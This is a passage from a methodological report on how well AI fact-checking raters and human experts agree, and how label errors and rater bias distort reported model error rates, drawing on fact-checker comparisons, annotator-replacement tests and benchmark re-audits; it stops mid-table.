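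Disagreement caused by carelessness comes closest to fitting the simple model. Different experts overlook different details, so extra votes or a discussion will remove many of the errors. Carelessness seems to have been common in the audit by Nahum and colleagues, where discussion resolved most of the two experts' differences.

Extra votes are less useful when experts have seen different evidence. If two of three experts find an old review article and the third finds the trial that overturned it, the majority label is wrong, although all three may have read their sources carefully. Sharing sources before voting would help more than adding a fourth expert who searches the same way.

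When experts disagree because they apply different standards, it is harder to say that either is mistaken. One expert may accept that a study of adults supports a claim about "people", while another wants evidence on children too. The majority label then reflects whichever standard was more common on the panel. An automated rater that applies the other standard will repeatedly lose marks on the same kind of claim. A developer could correct this by writing the standard into the instructions for both the experts and the rater.

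### How often do fact-checking organisations disagree?

Researchers have compared the verdicts published by organisations that check political claims. The results range from mediocre agreement to almost no conflicting verdicts, largely because the researchers counted disagreement differently.

Chloe Lim, a political scientist, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. Only about one statement in ten had been checked by both. On those, their ratings had a kappa of 0.52, according to the abstract of her working paper, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017). In the published version, *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), Lim reports that the two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods, so much of the disagreement was presumably over partly true statements.

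Lee and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They compared PolitiFact's verdicts with those of Snopes, another US fact-checking site, on 749 claims that both had checked between 2016 and 2022. After they adjusted for minor differences in the ratings, only one pair of verdicts conflicted. A reader commenting on Crowley's (2023) news article about the study quoted a figure of 521 identical ratings before the adjustment, and objected that the two organisations use different rating scales.

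PolitiFact and Snopes agreed on either 70% or more than 99% of ratings, depending on whether a small difference counts as disagreement. The lower figure matters to a developer who scores a rater by exact match with PolitiFact's ratings, because Snopes would get only about 70%. Converting the ratings to "true" and "false" would raise the achievable score but hide whether the rater can recognise a half-truth.

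The high figure may also depend on which claims were sampled. Lee and colleagues describe their matching claims as ones that several fact-checkers had debunked, and it is easier to agree about a claim that is plainly false. The same caution applies to Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), who compared how PolitiFact and the *Washington Post* rated false and misleading statements by Donald Trump. The two fact-checkers never disagreed about whether a statement was basically true or false, but they agreed only moderately about how deceptive it was.

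The one conflict between PolitiFact and Snopes came from the wording of a claim. *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news* (2023), a press release from Pennsylvania State University, reports that PolitiFact took "anyone" to mean "any American" and rated the claim "Mostly False". The verdicts could differ without either organisation being wrong about the facts. A rater would have matched one and contradicted the other, whichever reading it used.

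### Claims with more than one acceptable label

Ambiguous claims are common enough that researchers built a fact-checking dataset, *AmbiFC* (2021), around them. For such claims, the usual scoring method can mark a rater wrong for an answer that every expert would accept.

Suppose ten experts are judging the claim from the start of this report that strawberries contain a "significant portion" of the daily requirement of vitamin C. They all think "accurate" and "inaccurate" are both defensible, because fresh berries vary so much. If they have to choose one verdict and eight pick "accurate", that becomes the majority label, and a rater that answers "inaccurate" loses the mark. If they can instead select every verdict they consider reasonable, all ten will select both, and the rater's answer will count as acceptable.

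Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can work out from forced choices alone which labels people find reasonable. An eight-to-two vote could mean that everyone finds both labels reasonable, or that eight people are sure of one label and two are sure of the other. The remedy is to ask people for every label they find reasonable, or to add an option such as "maybe" and tell them exactly when to use it.

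Forced-choice labels are most misleading when people and automated raters resolve doubt in opposite directions. If experts tend to accept doubtful claims and a rater tends to reject them, they will disagree on most ambiguous claims even if they understand the evidence in the same way. In simulations of these conditions, Guerdan and colleagues found that ordinary agreement scores were unreliable for choosing an automated judge.

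They also tested the problem on real data, using online comments that people had rated for toxicity. One of the response options combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so nobody knows how many people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues tried several values for this share and calculated how often each of five AI models would make the same decision as people about which comments count as toxic. The table shows two of the models:

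| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 matches people | Mistral Small matches people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

The two models' ranking reverses between the top and bottom of the table. Claude scored higher throughout on agreement with the people's most common answer, because that calculation ignores the hidden share. These results are for toxicity, which is more subjective than factual accuracy, and the shares are assumed, not measured. But factuality studies merge labels in a similar way, as Song and colleagues did with "contradicted" and "unsettled".

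Clearer options also save money. In the simulations, one rating per item on a task with well-defined options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on an ambiguous one.

### Separating clear claims from contested ones

A single agreement figure combines claims that every expert finds easy with claims that divide them. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond correlation* for reporting agreement separately for the two kinds, because a high share of contested claims can make a poor automated rater look as good as a person.

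A rater can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, even if it answers at random. If two experts disagree about a yes-or-no claim, any third answer must match one of them. A coin toss therefore agrees with each expert on about half of the contested claims, while the experts agree with each other on none. If more than half of all claims are contested, the coin toss exceeds expert agreement overall. Experts who disagree this often are not a useful standard, but to some extent the same effect makes every rater look better relative to expert agreement.

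To test the idea on real labels, Elangovan and colleagues used MNLI, a collection of paired texts. Five people had judged whether the first text in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to asking whether a source supports a claim. The researchers compared the people's majority label with the most common answer from 20 runs of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters:

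| How people labelled the item | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha between model and majority | Items where model matched majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |

Over the whole set, the model seems to match people slightly better than they match one another. But on the items where all five people agreed, it matches them much less well than they match one another. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the model appears equal to people largely because of the contested items.

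The model probably trailed people on the clear MNLI items, but by much less than the table suggests. People have an alpha of 1.00 on these items because the researchers selected them for perfect agreement. A fairer comparison would be between the model and a sixth person, who would sometimes disagree with the other five. If everyone had the same chance of giving the usual label on every item, that chance would have to be about 90% for five people to agree on 58% of items (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). A sixth person would then match about 90% of the unanimous labels, compared with 89% for the model. A real sixth person would do somewhat better than 90%, because items vary in difficulty and the unanimous ones are mostly easy.

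On a similar dataset, SNLI, the model matched only 80% of the unanimous labels. The same calculation gives at least 89% for a sixth person, so the model's weakness there is real. The overall figures make the gap look small, with an alpha of 0.68 among people and 0.63 between the model and the majority. Reporting the unanimous items separately was worthwhile in this case, and it requires no extra labeling when a study already has several labels per item.

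Elangovan and colleagues also point out that a model makes different kinds of mistakes from a tired person. On MNLI, the 20 runs agreed with one another almost perfectly (alpha of 0.96), so most of the model's departures from the human majority would happen again on another run. Taking the majority of many runs removes little of this error, and statistics designed for random human error will not detect it.

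### A formal test for replacing an annotator

Developers usually have to decide for themselves whether a rater's agreement with experts is high enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time and asks whether the rater or that annotator agrees better with the rest. Suppose that three experts and a rater judge 100 claims as true or false, with these results:

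| Verdicts | Claims |
|---|---|
| All three experts and the rater agree | 55 |
| The experts agree and the rater dissents | 15 |
| One expert dissents and the rater sides with the other two | 15 |
| One expert dissents and the rater sides with that expert | 15 |

Each expert dissents equally often. The test first leaves out expert A and counts, for each claim, how many of the other two experts agree with the rater and how many agree with A. A does better on the 15 claims where only the rater disagreed, and the rater does better on the 5 where only A disagreed. The other 80 are ties, which count for both sides, so the rater is at least as good as A on 85 claims and A is at least as good as the rater on 95.

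The developer then subtracts an allowance from expert A's 95% because the rater is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues call this allowance ε and suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Subtracting 0.2 leaves 75%, which is below the rater's 85%. A statistical test checks whether the difference could be due to chance, which is unlikely here (p ≈ 0.01). The developer repeats the process for experts B and C, with a correction for running three tests. The rater passes if it beats at least half of the experts in this way, and in this example it beats all three.

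Yet this rater is clearly worse than the experts by their own standard. The experts agree with one another on 80% of claims, but the rater agrees with each of them on 70%. It also gave a different verdict on 15 of the 70 claims where all three experts agreed. It passes because the allowance is largest for experts, whose time costs most. Passing means the rater is good enough given the savings. To test whether it is as good as an expert, a developer would need to set the allowance to zero, and this rater would fail even at 0.1.

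*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the test, is stricter in this respect. It draws a random panel of human labels for each item, replaces one label with the rater's, and measures how much the panel's disagreement grows. By default, it allows an increase of one-tenth. In the example, pairs of experts disagree on 20% of claims, and putting the rater in one expert's place raises the average to about 27%. The rater would fail with this increase of about a third, provided it used "true" and "false" about as often as the experts. The new version also works when different people labelled different items. This suits factuality studies, because checking a long document takes so long that one person can do only a few.

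The results of both tests suggest that replacing human annotators with a model is often justified but never safe to assume. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompting. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models and 20 datasets, and 71 of 201 combinations passed. The number rose to 95 when they used the best of several prompting methods for each combination, but this figure is somewhat optimistic because they picked the best method after seeing the results.

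Neither test measures accuracy. Calderon and colleagues prove that a rater gets the highest possible score in their test by always repeating the annotators' majority label. A rater that knew the guideline was outdated would therefore score lower than one that didn't. More accurate models pass more easily in their simulations, but the simulated annotators make independent mistakes, which is the condition that makes agreement a good guide to accuracy.

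The original test can also pass a rater that never finds an error, if most of the items contain none. This matters for factuality because most claims in an AI model's answers may be true. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, experts rated how consistent news summaries were with their source articles, and 89% of the majority ratings were the top score of 5. Mistral-v3, the weakest of the six models on many of the other datasets, passed this part of the test because it also gave mostly 5s. The better models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a rater that gave every summary a 5 would pass. They propose giving more weight to items with rare labels, so that the few inconsistent summaries together count as much as the many consistent ones.

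## How accurate are experts on hard research claims, and can they still check a rater?

Huang and colleagues measured how accurately PhD students check AI-written research reports in their own specialities by mixing in hidden test claims. The students were right on only 60.8% of these claims. Their accuracy rose to 80% after they reviewed evidence from an AI agent that disagreed with them, and to 90.9% after two more rounds of review. Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are far more reliable at reviewing a rater's evidence than at labelling claims alone. The study supports this, but 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained planted errors, so it mainly measures how well experts catch errors and provides little evidence on how often they reject sound claims.

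### Five experts and fifteen reports

The students worked in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area they checked. Each student wrote six research questions, and three "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations, answered two of the six each. The student then picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. Huang and colleagues don't state how many students took part, but 15 reports at three per student implies five.

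Since a report can contain hundreds of claims, the researchers picked about 40 sentences from each, favouring those that were central to the report's argument or that an AI agent had flagged as doubtful. The students marked each sentence as supported, contradicted or inconclusive, and one unsupported detail failed the whole sentence.

The researchers planted each error by altering a real sentence from a report. One alteration swapped two studies credited with separate findings about antibiotic resistance in soil bacteria. Another changed "about one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to "one in every 300". A third made persistence the main factor in language learners' listening scores, when the original sentence had called it one of several. The other 23 hidden claims were narrow statements, and an AI model and then a person had confirmed that the cited sources supported them.

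Researchers can use hidden claims to measure experts' accuracy without knowing the subject better than the experts do, because they only have to confirm that their own alteration made the sentence wrong. About a month after the study, Huang and colleagues showed the students the hidden claims and explained how they had made them, and the students accepted 99.3% of the answers.

The students spent about two-thirds of their time on the 15 reports in the first, unaided round. If all of the study's roughly 400 hours had gone into these reports, that round would have allowed about 25 minutes per claim. The average was probably lower, because some of the hours went into a separate set of computer science reports. In a pilot, the researchers had found that attention faded over long sessions. The 60.8% accuracy is therefore for experts who had limited time to check claims that could take hours, and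 they might have done better with more time.

### Missed errors and wrongly rejected claims

Someone who answered "unsupported" to every hidden claim without reading it would have scored 84%. The students scored lower because they did not know that most of these claims were false and, presumably, accepted many that looked sound.

The students judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly. They missed between 33 of the 120 planted errors (if they got all 23 supported claims wrong) and 56 (if they got all 23 right), or roughly 28% to 47%. That is a poor result for people who knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

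Their accuracy on the reports' own claims is much less certain. Without the planted errors, only 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported, according to the final labels. With that mix, the students' accuracy depends mostly on how often they accepted supported claims, which Huang and colleagues do not report. The table shows three possibilities, all consistent with a score of 60.8% on the hidden claims:

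| Supported claims correctly accepted | Planted errors caught | Accuracy without planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 80% | 57% | 74% |
| 60% | 61% | 60% |

The figures in the last column are right only if natural errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. Natural errors could be easier, because the researchers designed the planted ones to look credible. But some planted errors took more patience than expertise to catch. Anyone who opened the two papers on antibiotic resistance could have noticed the swap, while a specialist who knew that both findings were real might not have checked.

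The chance selection of hidden claims adds an uncertainty of about 8 percentage points either way. With only five students, one careless or unusually careful person could shift the result further. The study gives good reason not to treat a single expert's label as certain, but it does not show that experts are wrong about 40% of research claims.

### When a rater challenges the expert

Huang and colleagues call their review procedure Audit-then-Score. A rater judges every claim in the dataset. When it disagrees with the current label, it submits its verdict with evidence and reasoning. An expert compares this with the existing label and explanation, and changes the label if the rater has the stronger case. The researchers score the rater only after this review, using the revised labels.

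In the first round, the students reviewed challenges from SmolAgents, a general-purpose AI agent running on GPT-4.1. They could tell its verdicts from their own, but the researchers did not tell them how accurate it was and warned them that both sides had made mistakes. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of hidden claims:

| Student at first | Agent | Student after review | Hidden claims |
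|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

After review, the students' labels were right on 80% of the claims, compared with 73% for the agent alone, so the students were right on some claims that the agent got wrong. They settled 51 of the 63 disputes (81%) correctly.

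The agent misled students on only 2.8% of all hidden claims, partly because it rarely contradicted a correct label. It did so 23 times, and the student gave in 4 times (17%). The students still resisted most of the bad advice, unlike the crowd workers who became less accurate when they saw a rater's mistaken verdicts.

Review did nothing for the 16 claims that both sides got wrong, since only another rater with different evidence could reopen them. In the next two rounds, Huang and colleagues used their own rater, DeepFact-Eval, first with GPT-4.1 and then with the stronger GPT-5:

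| Round | Claims students worked on | Time per claim, relative to first labelling | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labelling, unaided | 621 | 100% | 60.8% |
| Review of SmolAgents | 361 | 55% | 80.4% |
| Review of DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 30% | about 86% |
| Review of DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 30% | 90.9% |

Reviewing a challenge took less time than labelling a claim from scratch, and the three rounds together took about a third of the students' time. Skipping some disputes would have saved a little more time. When the researchers replayed the rounds with a random three-quarters of the disputes reviewed, accuracy still reached 89.5%, but with only a quarter reviewed it reached just 76.2%.

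### Did the experts weigh evidence or become more suspicious?

The students' final accuracy of 90.9% means they judged 130 of the 143 hidden claims correctly. Even if they got every supported claim right, they caught at least 107 planted errors, compared with at most 87 before the reviews. They therefore got better at finding errors, regardless of how they did on the supported claims.

The reason for the improvement is harder to establish because Huang and colleagues had no comparison group that rechecked the same claims without an agent's help. A second look alone might have revealed some errors, especially if the students knew which claims were in dispute. The students also became more familiar with the reports over the three rounds.

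Greater suspicion among the students could also have raised their score. When two sides dispute a planted error, the side that rejects the claim is right. If 84% of the disputed claims were planted errors, as in the whole hidden set, a student who always sided with the rejection would have settled 84% of disputes correctly, slightly more than the 81% the students settled correctly in the first review.

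The students ultimately accepted 73% of the claims outside the planted errors, so they were not simply rejecting everything. But some of the other 27% may be sound claims that they had become too suspicious to accept. With an overall accuracy of 90.9%, they could have wrongly rejected as many as 13 of the 23 supported hidden claims. Reporting accuracy separately for those 23 claims would have reduced this uncertainty, although a test with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims would be better.

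### Replacing the expert with another agent

Expert time is the scarcest resource in this procedure, so Huang and colleagues tested whether agents could do the reviewing. Each of three agents first judged the hidden claims alone, then reviewed another agent's verdicts and chose between those and its own.

In every pairing, labels were more accurate after review than before. When the two versions of DeepFact-Eval reviewed each other, the resulting labels were also more accurate than either version's alone. A weaker agent reviewing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that accuracy is limited by the evidence the two agents have found, not by the reviewer's skill at judging it.

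Another explanation is that the hidden claims made reviewing too easy. An agent that sided with the more sceptical verdict would have done well on them, regardless of who had found which evidence. Two of the agents also ran on GPT-4.1, and two were versions of the same rater, so they may have made the same mistakes and been unable to catch them in review. The experiment shows that agents can usefully combine their findings on planted errors, but it is weak evidence that they can replace experts on claims whose answers nobody knows.

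Requiring an expert and an agent to agree on every change did not clearly help. It raised accuracy from 86% to 88% in the second review but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third, a difference of one claim.

Huang and colleagues plan to leave most future updates to agents. Experts would return for periodic checks and for a full re-audit whenever the changes exceed 5% of the labels. Hidden test claims could show whether the labels were getting worse between those checks, but only for the kinds of error that the researchers had planted.

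### Scoring a rater on labels it helped to revise

DeepFact-Eval searches more deeply than the raters described so far. It reads the whole report for context, retrieves up to 40 sources and summarises them. It then asks detailed questions about each document, because a summary may leave out the detail that decides a claim. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches once more. The researchers compared it with other raters on all 621 claims, merging "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported":

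| Rater | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | not reported |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | $1.16 |
| The same, checking claims in groups of ten | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | $0.62 |
| FIRE | 58.5% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | negligible |

All the raters below the first row ran on GPT-4.1. A rater that accepted every claim would have scored about 60%, slightly higher than FIRE and SAFE, which judge claims from short search snippets. GPT-Researcher, an agent that reads more widely, accepted 99% of the supported claims, but a third of the claims it accepted were unsupported.

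The comparison favours DeepFact-Eval, as the re-audits of older datasets did, because the students had revised the labels in response to its challenges. They made no such revisions in response to SAFE, FIRE or GPT-Researcher. Huang and colleagues say they saw no need for another round because none of these raters did better than DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims, but a less accurate rater can still be right about some claims that a more accurate one gets wrong.

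The effect on DeepFact-Eval's score could be large. Assuming the students reviewed only the claims whose labels the rater disputed, as the procedure prescribes, the GPT-5 version matched about 71% of the labels before its review and 87% afterwards. Some of this rise comes from merging two labels before the final scoring. Much of the rest probably reflects real corrections, since the students' accuracy on the hidden claims also improved. But if the students accepted the rater's arguments too readily, their mistakes also raised its score.

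Bias in the labels probably doesn't account for all of DeepFact-Eval's lead. It was also the most accurate rater on the hidden claims, whose answers no review could change. It matched more than 80% of the labels in two older datasets, SciFact and Factcheck-Bench, before anyone re-audited them. SmolAgents may be more accurate than its score indicates, because the researchers had used it to find doubtful claims for the dataset, so its false alarms are over-represented.

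People still caught mistakes by DeepFact-Eval after reading its reasoning. One claim described several collections of questions as "multi-hop", meaning that each question requires combining several facts. The rater confirmed that a study had used these collections and accepted the claim without checking whether they were multi-hop. A human annotator rejected it because one of them, Natural Questions, consists mainly of questions that need only one fact.

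### Wrong labels in fact-checking datasets

Error rates are much lower when annotators only have to decide whether a document supports a statement. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,749 statements from 14 fact-checking datasets and judged 6.7% of the labels wrong and another 9.1% ambiguous. The datasets' annotators had varying levels of expertise.

To find the suspect labels, four AI models judged every statement, and three AI judges assessed the reasoning behind any verdict that contradicted the human label. This left 344 statements, and two of the researchers examined each one. They found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous statements and 68 cases where the model was mistaken. One ambiguous statement called a football team the "Red Devils", while the document called it "United". Readers who know that both names refer to Manchester United would accept the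 statement, but others might not.

The 6.7% is probably a minimum, because nobody reviewed labels that all four models accepted. An AI model had also removed about 42% of the original statements as too vague to verify, which probably eliminated many bad labels. But the reviewers read the model's reasoning before deciding, which may have led them to overturn some correct labels. The two reviewers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the statements, which suggests that even these decisions were difficult.

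Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous statements changed the ranking of the raters. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models that had found the suspect labels from this ranking. Huang and colleagues did not take this precaution with DeepFact-Eval. Excluding the four models removes the most direct source of bias, but the remaining large models may judge statements similarly. They would then benefit from corrections wherever the four models' judgments had differed from people's, which could partly explain MiniCheck's fall.

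### Wrong answers in exams written by experts

Checks of exam questions for AI models have found much higher error rates, even though specialists wrote the answers. The most closely studied case is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. Although these experts answered questions rather than labeling claims, an expert's mistake in either task makes a correct AI system look wrong.

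FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, used human and AI checks to review the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In the exam organisers' own check of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disputed about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

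The exam's original reviewers had little chance of catching such mistakes. According to the instructions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a review should take three to five minutes, and reviewers did not have to verify an answer if solving the question would take more than five minutes.

The way the organisers selected questions also concentrated errors. They generally rejected a question if leading AI models could answer it (Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*). A question with a wrong reference answer passes this test easily, because a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. If one attempt in twenty had a wrong reference answer, and models never matched a wrong answer, 3,500 of the 13,000 questions (27%) would have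 had wrong answers. This calculation is only illustrative, since later reviews removed many questions and some attempts may have been revisions of the same one, but it shows how experts who rarely make mistakes could still produce an exam with many wrong answers.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest re-check. Experts examined all 2,500 questions with help from AI models. They approved 668 as written, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the explanation of the answer, which does not affect a model's score, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers.

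We can use the results of GPT-5.2, one of the models Zhai and colleagues tested, to estimate how many revisions affected scores. Its accuracy rose by 38 points on the text-only questions where they had changed the question or the answer, and by 10 points on all text-only questions. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up about 26% of the total (9.95 / 38.04). Some changes only fixed formatting or clarified wording, so a smaller share of the questions had a wrong answer corrected.

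A correction does not always fix a simple mistake. One question asked how often an AI model would accept words proposed by an identical copy of itself. The original expert answered less than 100% of the time, because the computer's rounding can differ slightly between the two. The reviewers changed this to exactly 100%, which is correct for the method in theory, but the expert had described what may happen on a real machine.

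The revised questions were also unusually easy for AI models. GPT-5.2 answered 52% of them correctly, compared with about 40% of the unchanged questions. Perhaps the revised questions had seemed hard only because their original reference answers were wrong. The new answers may also lean towards the models' answers, since the experts saw AI-generated solutions while making repairs. Either explanation, or both, could be partly true.

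The largest reported error rate comes from mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of problems that expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI reported that a second expert review of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the share with errors at 42%. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, so most of the errors were repairable.

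The gap between 5% and 42% may partly reflect different definitions of an error, but it suggests that the expert reviewers missed most of the faults that the later review found. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours to solve, but checking a specific objection can be much quicker. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that experts can recognise errors they did not find themselves. Recognising an error is probably easier in mathematics, where a reviewer can often point to the step that fails, than in public health, where two sound studies may support different conclusions.

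## Is beating crowd workers enough to use a rater for comparing models?

Developers who replace crowd workers with an automated rater usually reason that they would otherwise pay those workers to label the claims. They argue that the rater is more accurate and much cheaper, so it should give a better measurement of how often each model gets its facts wrong.

DeepMind's researchers called SAFE "superhuman" because it beat crowd workers. According to VentureBeat, Gary Marcus said the word was misleading and compared it to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. Programs of that period could beat most amateurs but not the best players.

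Marcus's critics can reply that a developer buying labels doesn't need a superhuman rater, only one that is better than the crowd workers it replaces, even if both are imperfect. Both sides can be right, because Marcus's objection is about how the rater compares with people who are good at checking facts. That comparison matters to anyone who treats the rater's verdicts as true.

However, the real alternative to a rater may be paying experts to check a small random sample of claims. If 5% of a model's claims are false and the experts label 500 of its claims correctly, their estimate will usually be within 2 percentage points of the true rate. Whether 100,000 labels from a rater would do better depends on the last step of the argument, that more accurate labels give a better measurement.

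### From labels to a reported error rate

Suppose a rater catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. A model makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. The rater flags 40 of those, along with about 48 of the 950 true claims, so the developer reports an error rate of 8.75%. The next version of the model makes only 25 false claims per 1,000, and the same calculation gives 6.9%. The true error rate has halved, but the reported rate has fallen by only about a fifth.

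For any rater, the relationship is:

reported rate = *f* + (*c* − *f*) × true rate

Here *c* is the share of false claims the rater catches, and *f* is its false-alarm rate, the share of true claims it flags. In the example, the reported rate is 5% plus three-quarters of the true rate. Because of the false alarms, no model's reported rate can fall below 5%, and the factor of 0.75 shrinks every difference between models by a quarter.

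| True error rate | Reported error rate | Share of flagged claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 36% |
| 5% | 8.75% | 54% |
| 2.5% | 6.9% | 71% |
| 1% | 5.75% | 86% |

The reported error rate is correct only when the true error rate is 20%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that every imperfect rater has one such point, and that it overstates error rates below that point and understates those above it. A rater that was adequate for a model with many errors can therefore become misleading as models improve.

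Less accurate labels can give a better estimate of a model's error rate. Suppose that 100 of a model's 1,000 claims are false. Crowd workers miss 50 of them and wrongly flag 50 true claims, so they are 90% accurate, and their labels give the correct error rate of 10%. An automated rater misses 60 false claims and makes no other mistakes, so it is 94% accurate, but its labels give an error rate of 4%.

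The crowd loses its advantage if the developer wants to know how much a new version has improved. When the true error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the crowd's estimate falls from 10% to 7.8%, while the rater's falls from 4% to 2%. The crowd's estimate was correct for the first version, but only the rater's estimate halves, as the true rate did. A developer can't tell from accuracy alone which set of labels is better for either purpose.

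Real raters with similar accuracy can also distort error rates in opposite directions. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five raters on whether source documents supported AI-written statements. On summaries of media interviews, all five had a balanced accuracy of 68% to 72%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported statements that a rater accepts and the share of unsupported ones that it rejects.) GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the error rate by 12 points, while MiniCheck-RoBERTa, a small specialised model, overestimated it by 11. When a single unsupported statement was enough to fail a whole summary, the underestimate grew to 18 points and the overestimate to 21.

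### Random mistakes and repeated ones

Crowd workers make many mistakes, and even random mistakes only partly cancel out. If a model's claims are 5% false, a worker who mislabels a tenth of all claims at random would report an error rate of 14%, because far more true claims would be marked false than false claims marked true. Checking more claims would not lower that figure.

Independent mistakes do become less of a problem when several workers check the same claim. In the table, each worker catches 70% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, and workers make their mistakes independently:

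| Source of the label | Reported rate when 5% are false | Reported rate when 2.5% are false |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 13.0% | 11.5% |
| Majority of five workers | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| The rater | 8.75% | 6.9% |

The rater measures better than one worker but much worse than five. Running it five times would probably not make it match five workers, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, as Elangovan and colleagues found. But real crowd workers also share mistakes, as those in Jain and colleagues' study did. A real panel of five would therefore fall somewhere between the first two rows, and a good rater might well be more accurate than that panel.

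The rater's low price lets a developer check far more claims, which reduces sampling error but not the rater's bias. With 100,000 claims, the 95% confidence interval around the reported 8.75% would run from about 8.6% to 8.9%. A reader could easily assume that such a narrow interval is accurate, although the true rate is 5%.

### When a rater misses more of one model's errors

A biased rater can still rank models correctly if its catch rate and false-alarm rate are the same for every model, because a model with more false claims will get a higher reported rate of them. The reported differences between models will be smaller than the true ones, but still detectable with enough claims.

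Now suppose the rater catches only 60% of a third model's false claims, perhaps because that model makes subtler mistakes. If 6% of the third model's claims are false, its reported rate is 8.3% (0.6 × 6% + 0.05 × 94%). The third model then ranks above the model with 5% false claims, whose reported rate is 8.75%. The rater puts these two models in the wrong order whenever it catches less than about 68% of the third model's false claims.

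When models are mostly right, differences in a rater's false-alarm rate distort comparisons more than equal differences in the share of false claims it catches. For a model with a 5% error rate, catching 10 percentage points fewer of its false claims lowers the reported error rate by half a point, while wrongly flagging 1 point more of its true claims raises it by almost a full point.

Godbole and Jia found signs of both problems. Their raters often accepted unsupported statements that reused the source's wording, and often rejected supported statements that paraphrased it heavily. A model that copies from its sources would therefore look more faithful than one that puts the same facts in its own words. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo overstated the error rate by 7.3 points for small models and by 0.8 points for large ones, which widened the apparent gap between them by 6.5 points.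 Raters may also favour models related to them.

A rater that usually agrees with correct labels can still rank models in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a rater with an agreement rate of *r* can overstate or understate a model's score by as much as 1 − *r*. Because it can overstate one model's score and understate another's, agreement alone guarantees the right order only when the scores differ by more than 2 × (1 − *r*). To guarantee the order of models two points apart, a rater would need more than 99% agreement on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 grader agreed with its human checkers 75% of the time. Even if the checkers were always right, that would guarantee the order only of models more than 50 points apart.

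This is a worst case, and most raters will do better. But Dorner and colleagues also describe a plausible situation in which a judge reverses the whole ranking. Suppose that a judge answers 100 true-or-false questions itself, gets 80 right, and gives other models a mark whenever their answers match its own:

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Answers that match the judge's |
|---|---|---|
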